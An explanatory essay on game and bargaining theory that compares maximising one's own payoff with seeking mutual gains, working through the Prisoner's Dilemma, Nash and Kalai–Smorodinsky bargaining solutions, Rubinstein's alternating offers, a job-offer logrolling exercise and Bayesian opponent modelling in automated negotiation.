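# Seeking Mutual Gains or Maximising One's Own Payoff When the Other Party's Values Are Roughly Known

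## What are the two policies, and when do they recommend different acts?

Game theory and bargaining theory study situations in which what one agent gets depends on what another does. An agent often has some idea of what the other wants. For example, a buyer can guess that a seller needs cash quickly, and a government negotiating over a shared river knows roughly which of its neighbour's farms need the water. The agent can use that knowledge to look for arrangements that leave both sides better off, or to predict the other side's moves and take as much as possible for itself. These two policies often lead to the same act, but sometimes they lead to opposite ones.

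### The basic terms

An agent's *payoff* is what the agent itself receives from an outcome, such as money, water, or years out of prison. Its *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent its preferences, which may include concern for what others receive. A parent who gives the last slice of cake to a child gets no cake but may still rank that outcome highest. Game theorists often use "payoff" for the utility number instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* does, and much confusion about selfishness comes from mixing up the two senses.

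In the simplest kind of utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking of three outcomes as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. Representing choices under risk requires a function in which the relative sizes of the differences between the numbers matter too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build one in 1944. Its unit and zero point are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

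A *best response* is the act that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other does. When each party's act is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing its own act alone, and the pair of acts is a *Nash equilibrium*. In the game Hi-lo, two players each choose High or Low without consulting. Both get 10 if both choose High, both get 1 if both choose Low, and both get nothing if they differ. Each player's best response is to match the other's choice, so mutual High and mutual Low are both equilibria, though mutual Low is a poor one.

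Moving from mutual Low to mutual High is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that at least one party gains and no party loses. No further Pareto improvement is possible from mutual High, so it lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all outcomes with that property. An outcome on the frontier can still be unfair. When two people divide ten coins, every division that hands out all the coins is on the frontier, including one that gives all ten to the same person.

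The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and a party's *reservation value* is the least it will accept instead of walking away. Suppose the owner of a bicycle could sell it to a dealer for $200, and a buyer could get an equally good one elsewhere for $300. The owner won't accept less than $200, the buyer won't pay more than $300, and any price in between is better for both than the disagreement point.

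### Four policies under two names

"Selfish" and "cooperative" are too coarse for what follows, because between them they cover at least four policies.

An agent can treat the other party's behaviour as a fact of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory calls action on a passive world "parametric", and illustrates it by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person, who, unlike the rock, might dodge.

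An *own-payoff maximiser* takes the dodging into account. It asks, in the wording of *Philosophy of Game Theory*, "what will they do, given their beliefs about what I will do", and then picks the act with the highest expected payoff for itself. It uses the other party's values only to forecast their behaviour, however well it knows them.

A *mutual-gain seeker* may hold the same model of the other party. It fixes a baseline, looks for options that are better than the baseline for both parties, and prefers to act on one of them. A sum-maximiser needs no baseline because it adds up what the two parties get and picks the option with the largest total.

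Mutual-gain seeking and sum-maximising are easy to confuse because both take the other party's interests into account, but they can recommend different acts. Suppose the baseline gives each party 3, written (3, 3), and the alternatives are (10, 0) and (4, 4). The sum-maximiser picks (10, 0) because its total of 10 is higher than 8 or 6. The mutual-gain seeker picks (4, 4) because (10, 0) leaves the second party worse off than the baseline. If the second party has a veto, (10, 0) will fail in practice unless the first party can compensate the second. If both value some common currency equally, the first party could hand over 4.5 of its 10, and the resulting (5.5, 4.5) is better for both than (4, 4). The two policies therefore conflict most where such payments are impossible.

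Comparing sums also requires a common scale for the two parties' payoffs, which the Pareto comparison does not. If the numbers are utilities, doubling all of the second party's numbers leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. But the alternatives become (10, 0) and (4, 8), and the sum-maximiser switches to the second. The mutual-gain seeker does not switch, because it only compares each party's result with that party's own baseline.

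How serious this is depends on whether there is a right way to set the scale. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that there isn't, because nobody can measure the satisfaction in another person's mind. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, separates three comparisons that the debate tends to merge: whether one person's utility is higher than another's, how large one person's gain is relative to another's, and whether a person is above or below some meaningful zero. Maximising a sum requires only the comparison of gains. List accepts that evidence about behaviour does not determine this comparison, but argues that people can still set the scale by giving certain states of affairs moral significance, or by positing a fixed link between utility and something observable.

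That seems right as far as it goes, but the choice of convention can do a lot of work. One proposal that List reports, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, sets each person's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Apply it to the three outcomes above and the totals become 0.75 for the baseline, 1 for (10, 0) and about 1.14 for (4, 4), so the sum-maximiser changes its mind again. An agent that has only a rough estimate of another's preferences, inferred from offers or choices, is therefore in a better position to look for mutual gains than to maximise a total. It can learn from choices what the other prefers to what. The exchange rate between the other's satisfaction and its own has to come from somewhere else. (Dollars do share a scale, but a sum of dollars is not a sum of how much the dollars matter to the people who get them.)

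Because of this modesty, the Pareto test cannot rank some of the options that pass it. Both (4, 4) and (9, 3.1) are mutual gains from (3, 3), for example, and choosing between them takes another rule. Bargaining theory offers several. The result also depends on the baseline. Measured from (5, 2), the option (4, 4) is not a mutual gain, because one party's payoff falls from 5 to 4.

### A trade, a dilemma and a pursuit

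In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, and a shopkeeper holds both caps and will swap them only if both agree. An own-payoff maximiser in Bill's place agrees because 3 is more than 1. A mutual-gain seeker also agrees, because (3, 3) is better than (1, 1) for both, and so does a sum-maximiser. Even a Bill who has never considered Rose's tastes will agree if she proposes the swap, though he is unlikely to propose it himself.

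If the terms are open, the two policies can still recommend different prices. An owner who wants only money and knows the buyer will pay up to $300 for the bicycle will ask for $299. The buyer still gains a dollar, so the trade at that price is a Pareto improvement. Both policies recommend trading, but they can disagree about how to divide the gain.

Now take the shopkeeper away. Bill and Rose must each decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to hand over a cap. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off by 1 if he keeps his own, and the same goes for Rose. Both keep their caps and lose a swap that both wanted. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and that owes its name to Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners, each with an incentive to confess whatever the other does. Keeping the cap, or confessing,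 is "defecting"; handing it over, or staying silent, is "cooperating". Having both caps would be worth 4 to Bill. The usual numbers for the game make the temptation slightly larger:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoff comes first in each cell. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome off the Pareto frontier.

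An own-payoff maximiser defects here, and so does an agent that ignores the other party. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma points out, the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs, so knowing the other's values does not help it choose. Talking beforehand does not change this if nothing enforces the promises, and letting one party move first does not change it either. The second mover still gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting on a cooperator, and a first mover who foresees this defects too.

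If both players' payoffs are on the same scale, a sum-maximiser cooperates whatever the other player does. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector, though the defector gets all 5.

The mutual-gain seeker's choice is harder to determine, because it aims for (3, 3), which also requires the other party to cooperate. Take mutual defection, (1, 1), as the baseline, and let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates. If the agent cooperates, its expected payoff is 3*p* and the other's is 5 − 2*p*. The other's expected payoff is always above the baseline, but the agent's is above it only if *p* is greater than one third. If *p* is lower, a mutual-gain seeker has no reason to cooperate, and when the other is sure to defect, it defects as an own-payoff maximiser would. The two policies conflict when the other is likely to cooperate. Defecting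 has an expected payoff of 1 + 4*p*, so an agent that cooperates gives up 1 + *p*, or 2 when the other is sure to cooperate.

In a *fixed-sum game*, whatever one party gains the other loses, so there are no mutual gains to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five at the third. The fugitive wants to live and the pursuer wants him dead, by whatever cause, so no change of plan can please both.

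Knowing what the other party wants still helps a great deal here. A fugitive who ignores the pursuer takes the safe bridge, where she expects him, and dies. One who reasons about her sees that any predictable choice is fatal, so he chooses at random, with probabilities that make every bridge an equally good place for her to wait. These are about 30 per cent for the safe bridge, 33 for the rocks and 37 for the cobras, and they give him a 60 per cent chance of survival wherever she waits. Each one's best choice therefore depends on predicting the other, whereas in the single Prisoner's Dilemma prediction makes no difference to what an own-payoff maximiser does.

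### Does every agent maximise its own utility anyway?

One objection is that there are not two policies to compare, because every agent does what it most prefers. On this view, a mutual-gain seeker is just an own-utility maximiser who prefers outcomes that also benefit the other party.

The premise dates to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility as, roughly, whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about. Theorists who follow him accept that this makes "agents maximise their utility" a tautology. The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, called the result "definitional egoism", because anyone whose choices are consistent counts as maximising their own utility, whether "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Psychological egoism is a different doctrine. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, describes it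 as the thesis that perceived self-interest is always people's deepest motive, which could turn out to be false. Definitional egoism is true by definition, so it cannot tell anyone what to do.

It is best to accept the definition and include concern for others in the utility function. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, teach the term "self-interested" this way. Such an agent acts on its own view of which states of the world it likes, and may like states in which others do well. If two agents each care about the other's whole utility, their utilities risk being circular, because each depends on the other. The online post *Taking into account another's preferences* works through the algebra, and a commenter shows that if the mutual concern is not too strong, the agents choose exactly as they would if each cared directly about the other's own payoff.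 We therefore lose little by describing concern for others as a weight on their payoffs.

People who care about others can still come into conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory describes two saints who want nothing for themselves. One is devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, and choosing which city to nominate for aid puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, Tilley also grants that altruism does not always prevent the dilemma, but he describes one special kind that does.

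Suppose an agent cares only about its own payoff, where payoff means something that an observer could count without watching the agent choose. The tautology doesn't settle which policy would get this agent the most. It isn't obvious that maximising its own payoff would, because a policy can influence how others behave in a way that a single hidden act cannot.

The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that anyone who proposes cooperating in a true one-shot dilemma because mutual cooperation would be nicer has changed the payoffs, and therefore the game, rather than solved the dilemma. That is correct about the single act, because defecting is worth 1 + *p* more than cooperating for every value of *p*. But suppose that others respond to the kind of agent they think they face, and cooperate with a mutual-gain seeker with probability *q* and with an own-payoff maximiser with probability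 *p*. The seeker then does better whenever 3*q* is greater than 1 + 4*p*. If others never cooperate with a maximiser, this happens when they cooperate with the seeker more than a third of the time, but if they cooperate with a maximiser half the time, the seeker cannot do better.

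## When does self-interest alone give a reason to look for mutual gains?

Most trades and contracts need both parties' consent, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Bill can end up with both caps whether Rose likes it or not. A job candidate, for example, can't set her own terms of employment, because the employer has to sign too. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied situations of this kind, in which nothing that one party does without the other's consent can affect the other's well-being. If a court or a shopkeeper will also enforce what the parties agree, an agent that cares only about its own payoff has to get as much as it can on terms the other party will accept. Doing that well usually requires looking for mutual gains.

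### When the other party can refuse

Negotiation teachers use a recruitment exercise in which a candidate and a recruiter score points for each term of a job offer, and researchers have borrowed it for experiments. Two of the terms in the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Negotiator's Dilemma* (2014) are these:

| | Candidate's points | Recruiter's points |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 10% | 4,000 | 0 |
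| Bonus of 2% | 0 | 1,600 |
| 25 days' vacation | 1,600 | 0 |
| 5 days' vacation | 0 | 4,000 |

The points change in even steps between the extremes. If the two meet halfway on both issues, with a 6 per cent bonus and 15 days of vacation, each gets 2,800. If the candidate instead gets the full bonus and the recruiter gets his way on vacation, each gets 4,000. Trading concessions across issues so that each party gets its way on the issue it values most is called *logrolling*.

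Now suppose the candidate cares only about her own points. The recruiter has another applicant who would be worth 2,800 to him, so he will accept any contract worth at least that much. The issues are divisible, and the candidate makes the only offer. She would like all 5,600 of her possible points, but she has to give the recruiter 2,800. For each point she gives him, she loses 2.5 of her own if she concedes on bonus and 0.4 if she concedes on vacation, so she concedes only on vacation. She gives up 14 of the 20 disputed days, losing 1,120 points, and proposes a 10 per cent bonus with 11 days off. This contract is worth 4,480 to her and 2,800 to him.

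This offer lies on the Pareto frontier, and the reason is general. If some other deal gave her more and him no less, he would sign that one too, and she would have proposed it. If some other deal gave him more and her no less, she could trim his surplus and keep the difference. (There is a small exception. When she already has every point she could possibly get, she is indifferent to terms that matter only to him, and may leave him worse off for nothing. A mutual-gain seeker wouldn't.)

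The offer is efficient but lopsided, since the recruiter does no better than he would with his other applicant. The candidate still needed to know what he values to make it. If she had known only that he would accept half of everything, she could have proposed the even split and received 2,800 points. Knowing his priorities therefore gains her another 1,680 points, which gives her a reason to learn them even if she has no goodwill towards him.

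A real recruiter might refuse an offer that leaves him with the bare minimum. Lax and Sebenius, in *Manager as Negotiator*, list what makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer more likely to succeed: appealing terms, poor alternatives for the recipient, little sense of affront, and a credible claim that the offer is final. A selfish candidate has to allow for all of this, which can make her more generous. Suppose she has no other job offer and thinks the recruiter's true minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from 2,800 to 3,800. Her best offer gives him 3,800 and leaves her 4,080. She gives up so few points for each one he gains that it is worth making sure he accepts.

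### Frontier points as weighted sums

Another way to find frontier points is to multiply each party's utility by a weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. The sum-maximiser described earlier does this with equal weights. If both weights are positive, the chosen option is on the frontier, because any Pareto improvement would raise the total.

The reverse is also true if the set of possible outcomes is *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Every frontier point then maximises the weighted sum for some pair of weights, though one of the weights may have to be zero. Without convexity, some frontier points may not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose the only outcomes are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are on the frontier, but no weights select (4, 4), because one of the other two always has a higher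 weighted sum. If lotteries are allowed, (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier, because a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party 5 on average, which is better for both.

In the job example, let the candidate's weight be *w* and the recruiter's 1 − *w*. Maximising the weighted sum gives the candidate the bonus if 4,000*w* is greater than 1,600(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 2/7. It also gives her the vacation when *w* is above 5/7. Between those values, it gives the logrolled deal, worth 4,000 to each party, so the parties can disagree considerably about the weights and still agree on the terms.

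When the candidate's points have a weight of exactly 5/7 and the recruiter's have 2/7, every deal that gives her the full bonus has the same weighted total, however they divide the vacation. Her selfish offer is one of these deals. The ratio of his weight to hers is 0.4, which is also the number of points she gives up for each point he gains. A candidate with no concern for the recruiter thus behaves as if his points counted for 0.4 of hers, because he can refuse the deal. If he could not refuse, she would give his points no weight.

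Weights alone don't determine which deal the parties should sign. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that maximising one party's utility with no regard for the other is also Pareto optimal. A weighted sum also leaves out what each party could get elsewhere, and it cannot single out a point on a flat stretch of the frontier.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

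Fixed weights can fail altogether when the parties disagree about the facts. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90 per cent chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10 per cent chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

Halving the cake gives each of them 20. If they instead instruct the robot to give Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do this, because it divides the cake the same way whatever colour it sees. It gives Bob everything if Alice's share of the weight is below one third, gives Alice everything if her share is above two thirds, and halves the cake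 in between.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. When the parties have the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

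An own-payoff maximiser can exploit such a disagreement as well. If Bob will accept anything he thinks is worth 20, a selfish Alice should claim the whole cake when it looks red. When it looks green, she should offer Bob half with probability 7/9 and all of it with probability 2/9. This gives Bob an expected payoff of 20, by his own beliefs, and Alice about 28.6 by hers. She needs a model of his beliefs as well as his tastes to find this offer.

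It is less clear that these are gains that should reassure the parties. Someone who thinks red and green equally likely will expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, which is worse than halving the cake. Critch assumes that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own mind. But if Alice suspects that Bob has seen the sensor's test results, his eagerness to bet gives her reason to doubt her own 90 per cent estimate.

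### Which point on the frontier?

The candidate got 4,480 because only she could make an offer. Bargaining theorists have tried to work out what happens when neither party has that advantage.

Nash considered two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's tastes fully. He measured each party's gain from the disagreement point and assumed that lotteries over outcomes are available. He then required the following of any solution:

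- No available outcome is better for both parties.
- Changing the scale of either party's utility function makes no difference to the outcome.
- If the set of possible gains is symmetric between the parties, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it.

The only rule that meets all four conditions selects the outcome with the largest *product* of the two gains. To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such an outcome with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The set of outcomes therefore fits inside a large square, symmetric between the parties, with one side on the line where gains add up to 2. If every outcome in that square were available, the first and third conditions would require the rule to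 select (1, 1). The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so the fourth condition requires the rule to select it there too.

Nash's example is a barter without money between Bill and Jack. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill gives up the ball to increase Jack's gain, even though it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be only 56.

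In the job example, if the candidate has no other offer and the recruiter's other applicant is worth 2,800 to him, as before, the rule selects a 9 per cent bonus and 5 days' vacation because this deal gives the largest product of their gains. The deal is worth 3,500 to her and 4,200 to him.

The fourth condition is the controversial one. Suppose company policy caps bonuses at 9 per cent. Nash's outcome doesn't change, although the candidate has lost her best options and might seem to have a weaker claim. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced this condition with monotonicity, which requires that if one party can now reach more at every level the other might demand, that party should not end up with less. They showed that the new set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest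 gain it could have had while the other still accepted.

In the example, those largest gains are what each side would gain by making the only offer. The candidate could gain 4,480. The recruiter could take all 5,600 of his points, 2,800 more than his other applicant would give him. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each gets about 61 per cent of their largest gain, which leaves her with 2,732 and him with 4,507. The cap on bonuses now reduces her share to about 2,570, even though her bonus without the cap would have been about 7.5 per cent, which is already below the cap.

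| How they settle | Bonus | Vacation | Candidate | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues | 6% | 15 days | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Logroll fully | 10% | 5 days | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Candidate makes the only offer | 10% | 11 days | 4,480 | 2,800 |
| Nash's rule | 9% | 5 days | 3,500 | 4,200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 7.5% | 5 days | 2,732 | 4,507 |
| Recruiter makes the only offer | 2% | 5 days | 0 | 5,600 |

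All of these deals except the first are on the frontier. The candidate prefers Nash's rule and the recruiter prefers the other, and Nalebuff (2019) observes that negotiators pick whichever axioms favour them.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's result does not need his assumption of efficiency, which might seem to beg the question of whether self-interest leads there. A condition of individual rationality can replace it, requiring only that both parties do better than they would with no deal. This is much closer to what a selfish agent with a veto would insist on. The proof still relies on Nash's other conditions, including the disputed fourth.

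*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling itself, which none of the work above describes. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next offer. A share received one round later is worth only *d* times as much, where the *discount factor* *d* is between 0 and 1. Rubinstein looked for a *perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point in the game, so nobody relies on threats they would not carry out.

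Let *x* be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now. The proposer therefore offers exactly *dx*, and the responder accepts at once. Since 1 − *x* = *dx*, the proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*) and the responder gets *d*/(1 + *d*). With *d* at 0.9, the shares are about 53 and 47 per cent. With *d* at 0, refusal destroys the pie and the first proposer takes everything, as when the candidate could make the only offer. As *d* approaches 1, the shares approach one half each.

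More patient players do better. If the first proposer's discount factor is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.8, Rubinstein's general formula gives the proposer 71 per cent. If delay instead costs each player a fixed amount per round, a first proposer whose cost is even slightly lower takes the whole pie, and one whose cost is even slightly higher gets only as much as a round of delay costs the other player.

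The same reasoning applies to the job. If neither side has an alternative and *d* is 0.9, a candidate who makes the first offer gets about 4,118 points and the recruiter gets about 3,706. Both results would move towards 4,000, which Nash's rule also gives each side here, as the loss from delay shrank. If the recruiter again has his other applicant, worth 2,800, his threat to leave is not credible, because he gets more by staying. Under Nash's rule, the same applicant raised his result from 4,000 to 4,200. The result therefore depends on whether the disagreement point is what a party gets during a deadlock or what it gets by walking away for good.

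Details of the procedure can matter just as much. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the game gets longer and the cost of committing falls, the equilibrium shares swap, so the second mover, rather than the first, gets 1/(1 + *d*).

Self-interest does not guarantee efficiency either. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players play a further game while they disagree, which determines their payoffs until they reach a deal. If they are patient enough, there can be several perfect equilibria, some with long delays, even though both players are fully rational and know everything relevant. So two selfish agents can each have good reason to want an efficient deal and still lose part of the gain before they reach it. Self-interest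 gives an agent the strongest reason to look for the frontier when it can make a final offer, and a weaker reason when fighting in the meantime can influence the terms.

### Creating value and claiming it

In most of the formal models, each party already knows what the other wants. Real negotiators have to find out, and the information that helps them enlarge the total can also help the other side take more of it. Lax and Sebenius call this tension between creating value and claiming it "inescapable".

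They illustrate it with a metallurgist, Les Winston, whose former employer, Ammetal, is suing him over a production process. He has an even chance of losing and going bankrupt. Ammetal wants half his revenue for ten years and plans to build a large plant using the same process. Winston has secretly discovered a far cheaper process that will make the plant obsolete. Both sides would gain if Ammetal dropped the plant and developed the new process with him. If he only tells Ammetal about his discovery, the company will assume he is bluffing, and if he shows his work, the company may steal it.

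A friend suggests that Winston offer Ammetal 60 per cent of the revenue from his current process, more than it is asking for, as part of a joint venture deal. The offer would ruin him if he were bluffing, so Ammetal can infer that he isn't. This lets him show that he has another process without revealing how it works. The solution depends on finding an act that Winston could afford only if he were telling the truth, and many negotiators have no such option.

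MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simpler case. I have ten oranges, which I can't eat, and I love apples. You have ten apples and like both fruits equally. If I tell you my preferences, you can offer me one apple for all my oranges, and I am better off accepting. If I say nothing, we may never trade.

Still, a self-interested negotiator can do better by creating value than by only claiming it. A candidate who hides her priorities and fights for the same fraction of each issue would need more than 71 per cent of both to beat the 4,000 points she gets from logrolling. That would leave the recruiter less than 1,600 points, and he would refuse because his minimum is 2,800. The most she can win this way is therefore 2,800. The lecture notes similarly contrast such negotiations with the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a party may gain more from mutual openness, which reveals more issues to trade, than from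 exploiting an open opponent.

The full exercise has eight issues. Settling each at its midpoint gives each side 2,400 points, while the best joint deal gives each side 6,600. Of the 4,200 points that each side gains, 2,400 come from trades like bonus for vacation. The other 1,800 come from the job assignment and the location, where both sides want the same thing and lose points by settling at the midpoint.

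*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) gives some evidence that creating value and claiming it are distinct skills. In the competition between AI agents that it reports, the more dominant agents claimed more of the value in their deals, but dominance had no significant effect on how much value they created or whether they reached a deal. An agent that relies on dominance alone will tend to win a larger share of whatever value the pair happens to find, though this doesn't show that dominance is harmless.

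### When there is nothing to find

Sometimes the parties' interests are directly opposed. In the salary negotiation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *New Recruit Negotiations* (2010), the candidate gains 1,500 points for every extra $2,000, and the recruiter loses 1,500. As with the price of the bicycle, both may gain from a deal, but they can only argue about how to divide the gain.

An issue that offers no mutual gain alone can, however, help produce one in a package. The bonus by itself is a pure contest, and so is vacation. Mutual gain is possible only when the two are negotiated together and the parties value them in different proportions. A selfish negotiator should therefore check whether she can add an issue before concluding that interests are opposed.

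There may also be no deal that meets both parties' reservation values. In the job example, the most the candidate can get while leaving the recruiter 2,800 points is 4,480. If another employer has offered her the equivalent of 4,600, she should take that job. But whether the parties find an acceptable deal also depends on how well they search. If each requires at least 3,000 points, splitting every issue gives both too little and they may walk away, even though logrolling would give each 4,000.

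Finally, the parties may care only about relative standing. Lax and Sebenius describe organisations as places where people negotiate partly for status and relative advantage. In the extreme case, each party's utility is its own points minus the other's. Moving from 2,800 points each to 4,000 each is then worth nothing to either party, because the difference stays at zero. The game is fixed-sum even if both parties could score more points.

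Milder rivalry doesn't have this effect. If each party subtracts only a fraction *k* of the other's points, the same move raises both utilities by 1,200(1 − *k*), which is positive for any *k* below 1. One pure rival isn't enough either. If the recruiter wants only to outscore the candidate and she wants only points, both prefer a deal that gives her 3,900 and him 4,040 to the even split, because she gets 1,100 more points and he is now 140 ahead. Even two pure rivals can both gain from a deal if they also compete with third parties, because the deal can move them both up the ranking.

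## How does an agent search for mutual gains when its estimate is rough?

The candidate in the job example could calculate her best offer because she knew what every term was worth to the recruiter. Most negotiators have to estimate this roughly from what the other side asks for. Computer scientists have written programs that make such estimates and then look for offers that suit both sides. Because the programs follow explicit rules, researchers can see where errors arise and how much damage they do.

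### Inferring preferences from offers

A *preference model* is an agent's estimate of another agent's utility function. It is a special case of a model of another agent, which *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines as any function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action or its goals. In a negotiation, the history consists mostly of offers, and a single offer reveals little. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) puts the typical number of offers before agreement at only 5 to 30.

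Their program makes up for the shortage with assumptions. It assumes that the other party's utility is additive. Each term of a deal has a value between 0 and 1, each issue has a weight, and the deal's utility is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its issue's weight. This leaves out cases in which the value of one term depends on another, such as when a landlord accepts a dog only if the deposit is larger.

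The program considers every possible ranking of the issues rather than trying to find their exact weights. Earlier research had suggested that knowing the ranking is usually enough to find good trades. In each ranking of *n* issues, the issue *r*th from the bottom gets a weight of 2*r*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With two issues the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and with three they are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Ten issues have more than 3.6 million rankings, so the program needs shortcuts when there are many issues.

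The program uses a few simple shapes to describe how the other party might value the options within each issue. The other party may want as much as possible, as little as possible, or some amount in between, with the value falling in a straight line on either side of that amount. The program can approximate more complicated preferences by spreading its probability over several of these shapes.

The remaining assumption is about behaviour. To learn from an offer, the program needs some idea of how good that offer is for the party who made it. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that negotiators open with the deal they like best and then concede steadily, so that the offer made after *t* concessions has a utility of about 1 − 0.05*t* to its maker. A ranking that gives the offer roughly this utility becomes more probable, and one that gives it a very different utility becomes less probable. The likelihood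 of an offer under a given ranking is proportional to

exp(−(*u* − *u*′)² / 2σ²),

where *u* is the utility of the offer under that ranking, *u*′ is the predicted utility, and σ measures how loosely the program expects the other party to follow the assumed pace. Bayes' rule then multiplies each ranking's earlier probability by this likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Two rounds with numbers

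Suppose such a program negotiates for a café that wants to buy bread from a bakery. They must agree on a delivery time, between 4 and 9 a.m., and the time allowed for payment, between 0 and 40 days. The café wants early delivery and late payment, and the bakery wants the reverse. Getting its way completely on either issue is worth 50 points to the café. For the bakery, payment is worth 70 points and delivery 30, but the program has information only about which direction the bakery prefers on each issue. It starts by assuming that either issue is equally likely to be the more important one to the bakery.

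The bakery opens by asking for delivery at 9 a.m. and immediate payment. This is its ideal deal under either ranking, so the program learns nothing. The bakery then moves to 8 a.m. and, a round later, to 7 a.m., and still insists on immediate payment. With σ at 0.1, the program's calculations are:

| Bakery asks for | Predicted utility | Utility if payment matters more | Utility if delivery matters more | Probability that payment matters more |
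|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m., immediate payment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 a.m., immediate payment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 7 a.m., immediate payment | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 84% |

If delivery mattered more to the bakery, its second concession would have reduced its payoff by much more than the assumed pace allows. The program therefore assigns a higher probability to payment mattering more. Averaging over the two rankings gives payment a weight of 0.61 and delivery 0.39.

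Now the program has to reply. Suppose it has decided to ask for a deal worth 60 points to the café. Many deals fit that description, and choosing among them costs the café nothing. A mutual-gain seeker picks the one with the highest estimated utility for the bakery:

| Café offers (each worth 60 to it) | Bakery's estimated utility at the start | After one concession | After two | Bakery's true points |
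|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m., payment in 8 days | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 56 |
| 6 a.m., payment in 24 days | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 8 a.m., payment in 40 days | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 24 |

At the start, the three offers look equally good for the bakery. After two concessions, the first offer is clearly ahead, and it is worth 16 points more to the bakery than the compromise in the second row. An own-payoff maximiser would often make the same choice, because among offers that are equally good for the café it should send the one the bakery is most likely to accept.

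The estimate doesn't have to be good for this to work. The true weight of payment is 0.7 and the program estimates 0.61, but it would choose the same offer with any weight above one half. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2016), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, review ways of measuring the success of opponent models and advise matching the measure to the kind of model. The choice of measure matters here because an accuracy score would penalise the program for an error that doesn't change the deal.

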